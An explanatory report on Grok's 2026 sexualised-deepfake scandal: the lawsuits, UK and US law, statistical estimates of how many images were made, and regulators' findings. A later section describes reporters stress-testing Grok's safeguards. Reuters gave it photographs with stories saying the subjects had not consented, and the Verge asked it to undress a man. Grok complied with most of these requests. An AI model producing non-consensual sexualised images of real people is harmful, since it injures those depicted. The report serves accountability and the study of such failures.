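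InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, gives a version of the instruction that would help xAI more. It lifts restrictions on *fictional* adult sexual content and also requires Grok to refuse to help with crime. If that is the full wording, xAI can say it never permitted sexualised pictures of a real MP. But the wording helps only if Grok can tell fictional women from real ones, and Asato's lawyers could reasonably argue that "assume good intent" pushes it towards treating doubtful requests as harmless.

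#### The order she wants

In July Asato asked for a compliance order under section 167 of the 2018 Act, which lets a court tell an organisation what it must do to obey data protection law. She wants xAI to delete every copy of the pictures and to take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making images of her or training on her data. Separately, she seeks damages and a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully.

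xAI could delete copies on its own servers fairly easily, if it can find them. Blocking new pictures is harder. To recognise her face, xAI would have to store a description of it, an odd result for a privacy case, though one she could agree to. Even a good filter would occasionally fail, so a court would have to decide how reliable "effective" has to be. It would also protect only Asato, unless other women join the claim, as she hopes they will.

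Asato's lawyer Ravi Naik, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Labour MP Jess Asato sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfake images*, calls her case "one of the first claims" about whether a developer is liable for how it designed its AI. "One of" is appropriate because St. Clair sued earlier. InternetUA reports that Asato's lawyers went further and called it the first use of privacy law directly against an AI developer. This can't be true of privacy law in general, because the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was already investigating xAI under Canadian law, but it might be true of private lawsuits in England.

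Britain's new deepfake offence covers requesting such a picture as well as creating one. Asato argues that new crimes and better filters don't settle what xAI owes for harm already done. She compares Grok to a faulty car, where a recall prevents later accidents but doesn't compensate people already hurt. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, backed her suit "100%". By July xAI had filed no defence, and by 28 October the court had not granted the order.

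### What American law offers

Congress has passed one law on sexual deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It creates criminal offences for individuals and requires platforms to remove such material.

The main crime is knowingly publishing an intimate picture of an identifiable person online without their consent, whether the picture is real or generated. "Intimate" essentially means showing nudity or sexual acts. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime, but making one of an adult and keeping it private is not.

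The Act sets a maximum prison sentence of two years for publishing pictures of adults and three years for pictures of minors, with no minimum. Truthdig, which reports up to two years and harsher penalties for images of minors, is closer to this than Baldocchi, who gives a range of six months to two years.

Truthdig also describes a loophole for pictures that the @Grok account posts when a user tags it. The user has posted only a request, and Grok can't be imprisoned. Prosecutors might argue that the request is a way of publishing the picture, but that argument is untested. The loophole matters less for Grok.com, where people have to create and post the public links themselves.

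Platforms had a year to prepare before the removal duty began on 19 May 2026. The woman, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed written request that identifies the picture and includes contact details and a statement that she did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. The Act gives the woman no right to sue a platform that ignores her request.

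WIRED published its findings less than four weeks after this duty took effect, but they don't by themselves show that xAI broke it. The 48-hour period starts when the person depicted makes a valid request, and a journalist's question doesn't count as one.

#### The bill that would let women sue

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue in federal court, as Americans already can when someone shares a real intimate picture of them. Baldocchi says victims could collect $150,000 to $250,000 from anyone who knowingly makes, shares, or solicits and receives such a deepfake, or possesses one intending to share it. According to Truthdig, victims would have ten years to sue from discovering the picture or turning 18, and could ask to use a pseudonym.

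The bill would cover people who *solicit* a picture, including a user who asks @Grok for one and lets the account post it. It seems less useful against xAI, which could argue that its software produced the picture automatically and that the company knew nothing about it. A product liability claim like St. Clair's would therefore still be useful if it succeeded.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill in May 2025 with Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican. She had spoken to Rolling Stone in 2024 about deepfake pornography of herself. The Senate passed its version unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and sent it to the House. In the spring, Truthdig still described it as a proposed law. Nobody, including Ocasio-Cortez, can use it until the House passes it and the president signs it.

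### An example: a Grok.com link posted on X

Suppose a man makes a photorealistic nude picture of an American actress on Grok.com and creates a public link. Another man posts the link on X, where a fan sees it and tells her. Her options look like this:

| Whom she can turn to | What she can ask for | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| X | Removal of the post and of known identical copies on X | Within 48 hours of a valid request, if the post displays the picture |
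| xAI | Removal of the page on Grok.com | Within 48 hours, if the Act covers Grok.com |
| The FTC | Action against a platform that ignores her request | No fixed time |
| Police and prosecutors | A criminal case against whoever published the picture | No fixed time |
| A civil court | Damages under state law, or under the DEFIANCE Act if it passes | Probably years |

A woman depicted in a deepfake should write to X and xAI at the same time. If only X acts, the post disappears but the page it links to stays online, and anyone who saved the link can post it again. If only xAI acts, the link stops working, but any preview or copy on X may survive.

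The Act clearly covers X, because the public posts material there. But if a post contains only a link, with no preview, X could argue that it has no picture to remove. The Act less clearly covers Grok.com, because it applies to sites that *primarily* provide a forum for material from users, and most people go to Grok.com for a private conversation with a chatbot. xAI could argue that a few shared pages don't turn the site into a forum. The woman depicted could reply that a public page displaying a user's picture works like a post. If xAI won that argument, she would have to rely on the company's own rules, which set no comparable legal deadline. xAI might act anyway, as it seems to have done after WIRED's questions in June.

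Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* points out that a woman who wants to sue a user must first learn who he is. That may take longer than getting the picture removed. X and xAI may hold his email address or payment details, but she would normally need a court's help to get them.

If the picture showed the actress in a bikini instead, she would lose most of these options. The Act would probably not cover the video of St. Clair dancing, a clothed woman held captive by a giant man, or the video of Asato and the chloroform. The crime would not cover an obviously animated nude either, because nobody would mistake it for a real picture, though a removal request might still work. For images like these, an American woman depends largely on the platforms' rules and state law. Asato's data protection claim, if it succeeds, could cover all of them.

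Even for the nude picture, the 48-hour duty doesn't cover copies that people have saved to their own computers. It also doesn't require xAI to stop Grok from making another picture of her, which she would have to find and report as well.

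## January 2026: how many sexualised images Grok made

The @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues took both totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Estimates of how many of these images were sexualised vary, largely because researchers counted different things. The two best-known estimates are 1.8 million, for images of women only, and three million, for images of anyone.

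### The course of the wave

Requests to undress people had been increasing throughout December, and Musk publicised the trend on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Grok's average output then rose from about 35,000 pictures a day to about 490,000, about a week after X added the "Edit Image" button. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, posted that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the pictures.

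Output fell sharply after 8 January, when xAI limited @Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. The proportion of pictures showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, also fell. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that the share was about half around the turn of the year and below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

X announced its ban on undressing real people only late on 14 January, so most of this drop probably came before the ban. Limiting image generation to subscribers might explain some of it. Verified users made 22% of the pictures before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. But if subscribers had wanted the same pictures as everyone else, the total would have fallen and the sexualised share would have stayed at about half. Either subscribers wanted different pictures or X had already added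 filters, and AI Forensics thinks filters are more likely.

After the pledge, Conger and colleagues found, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

### What each study counted

AI Forensics published the earliest large study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. It covered 20,000 pictures that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud used a small version of Google's Gemini model to judge whether each picture showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they wore minimal attire. The model classified 53% of all the pictures as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of those pictures showed women. Bouchaud did not claim that the collection was complete or try to estimate a total for X.

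Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, looked at @Grok's images over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story that The Star republished. She also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The story doesn't explain how she classified them.

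The New York Times analysed a larger sample, 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January. It used one AI model to pick out those containing women and a second to identify which of those were sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the pictures were sexual images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million pictures from the full nine days gave 1.8 million, which the newspaper called a conservative estimate.

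The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures posted between 29 December and 8 January. Its definition of "sexualised", which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes, took in photorealistic pictures of three kinds:

- a person in a sexual position, angle or situation
- a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing
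- sexual fluids

Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify the pictures. The results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised pictures in the sample, or about 65%. Applying that share to all 4.6 million pictures gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised pictures.

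Part of the gap between 1.8 million and three million arises because the newspaper left out men and CCDH covered two more days, though these were fairly quiet. Bouchaud's figures provide a rough check on the newspaper's. In Bouchaud's data, 53% of pictures showed minimal attire and 81% of those showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all pictures, close to the newspaper's 41%. These two studies overlap by only a day, so the match could be partly luck.

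CCDH's definition of "sexualised" covers a woman in an ordinary swimsuit and a man in swimming trunks. IBTimes UK, in its article on the June findings, and Red Hot Cyber both called CCDH's three million images "explicit", which the count doesn't support. The count also doesn't support the headline of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), which calls all of them deepfakes.

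### How far off the estimates could be

None of these outlets gives a margin of error for the three million, but we can calculate one from the sample size. With 20,000 pictures drawn at random and a share of 65%, chance alone would move the share by about 0.7 percentage points either way (at the 95% confidence level). That is about 31,000 pictures on X as a whole, so the range is 2.97 to 3.03 million.

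The classifier could have introduced an error roughly ten times the sampling error, even if it did as well on these pictures as in the test. Red Hot Cyber reports that GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged pictures that are sexualised with the share of sexualised pictures that the model flags. If both shares were 95%, the wrongly flagged pictures and the missed ones would cancel out and the total would be right. But the model could also get this score by never flagging a picture wrongly and missing almost a tenth of the sexualised ones, in which case the true total would be about 3.3 million. If it instead missed none and almost a tenth of its flags were wrong, the true total would be about 2.7 million.

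The New York Times also gave no margin of error. If its 525,000 pictures were a random sample, the sampling error would be less than 0.2 percentage points, and nearly all the uncertainty would again come from the models. Bouchaud checked 100 pictures by hand and wrote that they confirmed his percentages, but a check of that size can only confirm a figure of 53% to within about ten points.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), an academic study of a later period, used an open-source model to find conversations in which a user requested sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human annotator checked them all and confirmed only 1,526, so the model alone would have overstated the total by 73%. Its task was much harder than CCDH's, because it had to assess the request as well as the image and determine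 whether the person was real. The January totals are unlikely to be inflated by that much, but they went through far less human checking.

#### The estimate for children

CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of apparent children in its sample. Each picture in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives the published estimate of 23,338. Chance affects this estimate more because 101 is a small number, and the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's staff checked all the pictures of children to confirm that the subjects were clearly minors. This excludes adults counted by mistake, but it can't find children the model missed. CCDH also estimated that Grok made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which are not included in the 23,338.

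In a collection of the same size, Bouchaud found about a third as many as CCDH, identifying 30 pictures of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young children. Chance can't explain the difference, but it may be because his collection mostly predates the surge and CCDH's definition also covers sexual poses.

CCDH's Imran Ahmed described Grok as "a factory for the production of sexual abuse material", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). CCDH's definition is broader than child sexual abuse material because it includes swimwear, and many of the 23,338 images might not meet a legal test. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The estimate does not strictly contradict this denial, which is very narrow because it covers only naked images. In one picture from the sample, a user had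 Grok alter a schoolgirl's selfie to put her in a bikini.

On 15 January, 29 of the 101 pictures were still publicly available (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). Engadget adds that even where X had removed a post, the image still opened at its direct address.

### 190 a minute or 6,700 an hour

News reports turned the estimates into rates, and the rates are easy to confuse. Three million pictures over 11 days is about 273,000 a day, 11,400 an hour or 190 a minute. Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour sounds more alarming than 190 a minute, but it is a little over half as high:

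| Estimate | Period | Per day | Per hour | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, sexualised images of anyone | 29 December to 8 January | 273,000 | 11,400 | 190 |
| New York Times, sexualised images of women | 31 December to 8 January | 200,000 | 8,300 | 139 |
| Oh, suggestive or nudifying images | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | 161,000 | 6,700 | 112 |

Oh's lower rate seems to come from counting far fewer pictures overall, not from a stricter definition of "sexualised". She classed 85% of Grok's pictures as sexualised, against CCDH's 65%. If that percentage applies to the same 24 hours as her rate of 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour, she counted about 7,900 pictures of every kind an hour. The New York Times total averages about 20,000 an hour.

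Oh's collection may have caught only part of what @Grok posted, in which case 6,700 an hour is too low. It seems less likely that 5 and 6 January were slow days, because Bier was boasting about record engagement at the time.

A still smaller figure comes from Copyleaks, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated content. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes the company's estimate for 31 December of "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute in the observed image stream". This covers only the images Copyleaks saw, and nobody can scale it up without knowing what fraction of Grok's output they were. Indicator also misreports Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for 24 hours, making it 24 times too small.

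The Star reports that the other top five websites for such pictures "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour". heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* took 79 to be the five sites' combined output, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs. If each site averaged 79, Grok produced 17 times their combined output. Either way, X had become by far the largest known source, though Oh's category for X included merely suggestive pictures, while the figure for the other sites covered undressing.

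Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the average rate CCDH reported, @Grok posted that many sexualised pictures in under four hours. The comparison is more useful for judging volume than harm, because a pornographic video is more serious than a picture of someone in a bikini.

### Famous women and everyone else

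CCDH named ten public figures whom it had identified in sexualised pictures. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* lists them:

- the singers and rappers Selena Gomez, Taylor Swift, Billie Eilish, Ariana Grande, Ice Spice and Nicki Minaj
- the actresses Christina Hendricks and Millie Bobby Brown
- the politicians Ebba Busch, deputy prime minister of Sweden, and Kamala Harris, the former American vice-president

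The pictures of children in the sample included four child actors.

CCDH found these people in a sample of less than half a percent of the pictures, so Grok users had almost certainly made pictures of many other famous women. The list doesn't include the number of pictures of each person.

Most of the people in Grok's pictures were probably not famous. Gemini identified a public figure in only 6% of Bouchaud's collection, or about 1,200 pictures. It would have missed people with a modest following, so the true share is somewhat higher. The most common were Donald Trump, Musk and the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo, Lionel Messi, Diego Maradona and Pelé. Bouchaud did not report how many of the 1,200 pictures were sexualised, and given who appeared most often, many may have been jokes or propaganda. The number of celebrity deepfakes therefore can't be estimated by taking 6% of CCDH's three million.

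Maddie, a 23-year-old student quoted in The Star, is closer to the typical case. She had posted a photograph of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had asked it to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the pictures to X, but she never got a response.

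### Real people and consent

CCDH did not look at users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell an edited photograph of a real woman from a picture of a woman Grok had invented. AFP notes that CCDH gave no figure for pictures made without consent. The three million include some pictures that nobody would call abuse. For example, if a swimwear model asked Grok to change the background of her own photograph, the result would count as sexualised, even though she consented and Grok added nothing sexual.

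The 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok in Bouchaud's dataset offer some indirect evidence about consent. About 95% were replies to another post, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not posted the original. The most common words in requests for pictures included "her", "remove" and "bikini". This looks much more like strangers editing women's photographs than like people inventing characters or improving their own selfies. But the 97.5% isn't an estimate of how many pictures lacked consent, because it covers every kind of request, including questions about the news, and only about a quarter of the posts asked for a picture.

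Fontana and colleagues tried to measure abuse more directly, using conversations from 19 February to 27 March. They counted a case only if the user had asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok had supplied it. Of the 50,041 conversations in which Grok made a picture, 1,526 (3.05%) met both conditions. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person depicted and so may have consented. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. That figure is still approximate, because a user can lie about who is in a photograph, and a woman may have agreed to a request that someone else typed.

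CCDH's 65% and this 3% measure different things, so they don't show that sexual abuse on Grok fell by 95%. Some of the January pictures would not have met the later study's stricter definition, and nobody has worked out how many. Every conversation in the later study also took place after xAI's restrictions. The drop AI Forensics found, from about half to below 10%, is a better guide to the change because both figures are based on minimal attire.

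The later study also found that nine accounts made 20% of the confirmed requests. Suspending persistent offenders, as X promised in January, could therefore remove a good deal of the abuse, though most of the 839 users involved appeared only once.

All the totals count pictures rather than people, so three million pictures could show far fewer than three million women. BBJess, an influencer quoted in The Star, said the pictures of her got worse after she criticised them on X, so at least some women appear repeatedly.

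### Why the pictures on X could be counted

Because @Grok's replies are public, a researcher can estimate the total number of sexualised images from the number of pictures in the feed and a sample in which each picture has about the same chance of selection. The share of sexualised images in the sample applies, within a margin of error, to the whole feed.

Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that lets researchers request platforms' public data, but X declined. They set up ten accounts that opened @Grok's page of replies at random times each day and saved the conversations shown there, usually about twenty at a time. They collected two million conversations in five weeks. This method misses posts that users or X delete quickly. The researchers also lost 1,436 conversations because the pictures were no longer available when they came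 to analyse them. If X removes the worst pictures first, the sample will make Grok look a little better than it was.

Grok.com has no public feed to sample, but some of what people made there became public in January. According to heise online, Google had indexed material that users passed on with Grok's "share" button, apparently without realising that anyone could then find it with a search. It included photorealistic sexual videos, some apparently of famous women, and some with added blood.

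AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the material showed nudity or sexual activity. It also found deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who might be minors, which it passed to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of child abuse material. AI Forensics does not explain how it chose the conversations, so readers cannot use them to estimate how much of what people make on Grok.com is sexual, and the same is true of the links WIRED gathered in June.

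The 2,000 conversations show that Grok.com produced material far more explicit than what @Grok was posting on X, where most sexualised pictures were of people in bikinis or underwear. The three million figure does not include any of the Grok.com material.

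## Reporters' tests of the safeguards, January to April 2026

Between January and April, four news organisations checked whether Grok had stopped undressing people. Journalists at The Guardian, Reuters and The Verge gave Grok photographs and asked it to sexualise the people in them, while NBC News looked at what users were posting on X. All four found that Grok still made sexualised images of real people. The Reuters test is the most informative about the filters because Reuters recorded how many requests failed and how many worked.

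### Videos from the standalone app

The Guardian, a British newspaper, tested Grok's standalone app within days of X's announcement on Wednesday 14 January. Its journalists used the app to turn photographs of real, fully clothed women into short videos of people stripping to bikinis. Diciu, who covered the test for the British radio station LBC, adds that the journalists could then post the videos on X without any sign of moderation.

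This was a failure by X as well as by Grok. X had said its rules against unwanted sexual content applied however users made the material, so it could not excuse the posts by saying the videos came from a separate app. How badly X failed depends on how long the videos stayed up, because X relied partly on removing material after people posted it.

Whether Grok broke the pledge by making the videos is less clear, because X's announcement had not mentioned the app or video. xAI later told the Canadian regulator that its block on sexualised deepfakes had reached Standalone Grok on 14 January. If so, the block either did not work yet or did not cover a video of a real woman undressing to a bikini.

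One video proves that Grok could still do this, but not how often it would. The app had practically no filter against such requests if the journalists succeeded at the first attempt, but it was blocking nearly all of them if they needed fifty.

The result fits what AI Forensics found on Grok.com, where the material was far more explicit than on X. As of 19 January, the organisation was still finding Grok Imagine material showing people it suspected were minors.

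### Reuters' 98 requests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They ran one round of requests from 14 to 16 January and another on 27 and 28 January. The news agency published the results on 3 February in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the detailed figures appear in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*:

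| Round | Requests | Requests that produced sexualised images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The reporters gave Grok a made-up story with the photographs, saying that the person shown was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had survived abuse, or that they wanted to use the picture to humiliate that person. In one exchange, Grok kept making sexualised pictures of a man after the reporter said he was a victim of childhood abuse, did not consent and was now crying.

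One of xAI's real difficulties is that a filter can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. These stories removed that difficulty, because the user told Grok that the person had not consented. Real abusers seldom volunteer this, so the requests should have been unusually easy to recognise as abusive.

In 31 of the 45 successful requests from the mid-January round, the reporter had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, the reporter had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. These counts total 48, so at least three requests included both warnings.

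Warning Grok that the person was vulnerable can't have made much difference. The Independent does not report how many of the ten unsuccessful requests included such a warning. If all ten did, requests with a warning worked 31 times out of 41, or 76% of the time. If none did, they worked every time.

Grok also rarely gave a clear refusal. Over the two rounds, 24 requests produced no sexualised image of the person, but Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others it didn't respond, returned a generic error message or made pictures of a different, apparently AI-generated person. Substituting another person might be a deliberate safeguard, and it does spare the real one. Reuters could not always establish why a request had failed, and some failures may have been technical faults, so its figures may overstate how often the filters worked.

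The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, and Grok did not produce any. The success rates therefore apply to bikinis and sexual poses and can't be used to estimate how often Grok would have made pornography.

#### How other systems and xAI responded

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images, usually with a warning about non-consensual content.

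This is a fairer comparison than the one WIRED made in June, which used requests that had already worked in Grok. The Reuters reporters wrote their own requests, and Grok could have refused them all. A small sample is enough to show the difference. If one of the other systems complied 82% of the time, as Grok did in the mid-January round, it would refuse five separate requests in a row only about once in 5,000 tries.

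The wording of the refusals also suggests that consent played some part. In one reply, ChatGPT said that editing a person's image without consent violated "ethical and privacy guidelines". But a chatbot's explanation of a refusal may not match what triggered it. ChatGPT might have refused to make the same picture of a consenting adult and given a different reason.

X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about the images. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". Neither company would say whether it had changed Grok between the two rounds, which might help explain why the success rate fell.

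### Did Grok improve between the two rounds?

The success rate fell by 14 percentage points in less than two weeks. Reuters could not tell whether the fall came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. xAI may have improved the filters after Reuters asked it for comment, five days before the late-January round.

Grok can respond differently to the same request, so a small number of requests gives only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate. For 45 successes out of 55, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) for that rate is 70% to 90%. For 29 out of 43, it is 53% to 80%. Both rounds are consistent with an unchanged rate of, for example, 75%.

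A more direct check is to calculate a range for the change itself, which runs from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of about 3 points. The filters might therefore have improved a lot or not at all. If the 98 results were split at random into groups of 55 and 43, the groups would differ by at least as much as the real rounds did about 15% of the time.

Reuters would have needed a much bigger test to tell whether the rate had fallen. If the underlying rate had dropped from 82% to 67%, about 140 requests in each round would have given an 80% chance of detecting it.

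Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each request were independent, and some of the reporters' requests were follow-ups in the same conversation. If Grok was more likely to comply after complying once, 55 requests provide less information than 55 separate conversations would. A different mix of requests in late January could also have changed the success rate without any change to Grok.

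The mid-January round was also a slightly unfair test of the pledge. The reporters began on 14 January, and X announced its restrictions late that day, so some requests may have come before the announcement. Others arrived while the companies were still putting the restrictions into effect.

The late-January round is a better test because the companies had had nearly two weeks to act. Grok still complied with 67% of the reporters' requests, and even the bottom of the range for that rate is above half. We can't tell from these figures whether Grok was improving.

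It is also unclear whose photographs the reporters used. Two-thirds of the reporters were men, and The Independent does not give separate results for pictures of men and women. If Grok complied more often with requests to undress men, the overall success rate could be higher than the rate for women.

### Undressing men

A test by The Verge, an American technology site, suggests that Grok undressed men more readily than women. One of its reporters uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok did so for free in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which didn't require an account.

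Grok put the reporter in bikinis, fetish gear and a series of sexual positions. It also added a naked companion and, unprompted, showed genitalia through mesh underwear. It rarely refused, though it sometimes blurred the result. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) covered the findings on 3 February, the same day Reuters published its own.

The reporter uploaded photographs only of himself and had agreed to the edits, so the pictures of him were not NCII. But Grok had no reliable way to check this, so anyone with a photograph of him could presumably have got similar results.

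The evidence that Grok treated women differently is weaker. ProPakistani's headline suggests that Grok no longer undressed women at all, but the article reports only that Grok appeared to have stopped "in some cases". Engadget stresses the "maybe" in its headline. The Independent describes a picture of a woman in a bikini that Grok made for a Reuters reporter after being told that the reporter had not asked her permission.

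If there was a difference, xAI may have tuned its filters to catch the kinds of requests that had caused the scandal, most of which targeted women. That would reduce the most common form of abuse, but it is hard to reconcile with X's promise, which covered "real people" of either sex.

Later data from public posts show no sign of such a difference on the @Grok account. In their February and March sample, Fontana and colleagues judged that 80.9% of the people in the pictures they confirmed as sexualised looked feminine and 19.1% masculine. Around the turn of the year, before the restrictions, Bouchaud had found women in 81% of pictures showing minimal attire. If @Grok had become much stricter about women than about men, the proportion of women should have fallen.

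This comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions and users may have changed whom they targeted. The Verge tested the chatbot, the app and the website, but not @Grok's public replies. The difference may have existed only in those replies, or xAI may have removed it by late February.

#### Apple's review of the app

Apple had been examining the same problem privately. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter that Apple sent to three American senators on 30 January and that NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that both the X and Grok apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It then judged that X had largely fixed its app, but it rejected an update to the Grok app and warned that it could remove Grok from its store.

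Apple later approved another version of the Grok app, having concluded that it had "substantially improved". Since the letter mentions the approval, Apple must have given it by 30 January. The Verge's findings, which included the Grok app, were circulating four days later. Unless the reporter ran the test before xAI's latest changes, an app that Apple had approved could still undress a man on request. This doesn't contradict Apple's conclusion, since an app can improve substantially and still fail often.

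Apple's threat probably gave xAI a stronger reason to act than any newspaper's test did, since removal from the App Store would have cut off new iPhone users.

### What NBC News found on X in April

In April, the American broadcaster NBC News reviewed sexualised images of real people that users had posted publicly on X. According to NewsX, an Indian news outlet, NBC found dozens from the previous month and reported on short videos as well as pictures. The Next Web concluded from NBC's reporting that the restrictions had reduced the problem but not fully resolved it.

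The January tests by Reuters and The Verge showed only that Grok would make such images when reporters asked for them. NBC's review showed that other people were asking for such images, getting them and posting them three months after the pledge.

X responded that it strictly prohibited users from making "non-consensual explicit deepfakes" or undressing real people with its tools, in a statement quoted in *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (Kanchwala, 2026). X also said that xAI had "extensive safeguards", including continuous monitoring of public use, real-time analysis of evasion attempts, filters on requests and frequent model updates.

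Outlets disagree about what X was responding to. IBTimes UK links the statement to an NBC report similar to WIRED's June investigation, while Kanchwala links it to NBC's story about Apple's letter. X may have used the same statement for both.

The statement is more informative than "Legacy Media Lies", but X listed measures without saying how many requests the filters had blocked or how many images it had removed. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether NBC had found rare exceptions or a small part of a large problem.

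### Why the results can't be compared directly

Comparing Reuters' 67% in January with NBC's "dozens" in April doesn't show that Grok had improved, because the first is a rate and the second is a count. Reuters ran a controlled test in which the reporters chose the requests and counted every attempt. The result is a success rate for those requests, and it doesn't show whether anyone else was making similar ones. At that rate, ten such requests a day would produce about seven abusive pictures, and ten thousand would produce about 6,700.

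Unlike a test, a review of posts shows what real users make and whom they target. But a review like NBC's doesn't show how many requests Grok refused or how many images the reporters missed, so the dozens of images it found can't be used to work out how often Grok makes them. The same is true of WIRED's.

The number found also depends heavily on how hard people look. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations, an average of 41 a day. At that rate, their automated collection picked up about as many cases in two or three days as NBC found in a month. The definitions differ and the two periods may overlap only partly, but NBC's dozens were clearly far from all the sexualised images on X.

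Billie Eilish and the actress Sydney Sweeney each appeared in 28 of the conversations, more than anyone else the researchers' model identified, followed by Donald Trump with 20. The model classed 24% of the targets as celebrities, 25% as people who make online content and 23% as private individuals. These percentages are rough because the model's categories matched human judgements only 52% of the time in a check.

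Random sampling also let Fontana and colleagues calculate a rate of about 3%, as a share of all conversations in which Grok made a picture of any kind. This is consistent with the 67% from Reuters, which is a share of only the requests for sexualised pictures.

The 3% figure also doesn't measure how well the filters worked, because the researchers left out conversations in which Grok made no image. Suppose Grok makes 1,000 pictures and 30 of them sexualise real people. If users sent 40 requests for such pictures, the filters stopped a quarter of them. If users sent 300, the filters stopped nine-tenths. The figure would be 3% in both cases.

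Fontana and colleagues had no comparable data from before the pledge, so they could not say whether the restrictions had lowered the rate. The rate was in the low single digits on most days of their study, but it rose above 4% on several days and once passed 6%, so a single burst of activity does not explain the total.

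## The Canadian privacy finding of June 2026 and other regulators' cases

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X Corp. and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), by letting Grok make sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent. He published his conclusions on 11 June 2026, the day before IBTimes UK and Clubic covered WIRED's findings. Unlike reporters and researchers, who had to judge Grok's safeguards from outside, he could question the companies directly.

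The Commissioner called the complaint well-founded, meaning that he found a breach, and not resolved, meaning that the companies had not shown they had fixed it. The headline of BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* goes slightly further than he did. He said the companies had not proved that their newest safeguards worked, but he did not find that the safeguards failed.

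Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened the case on 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) described it as an expansion of an inquiry into X Corp. that began in February 2025 after a complaint, plus a related investigation of xAI.

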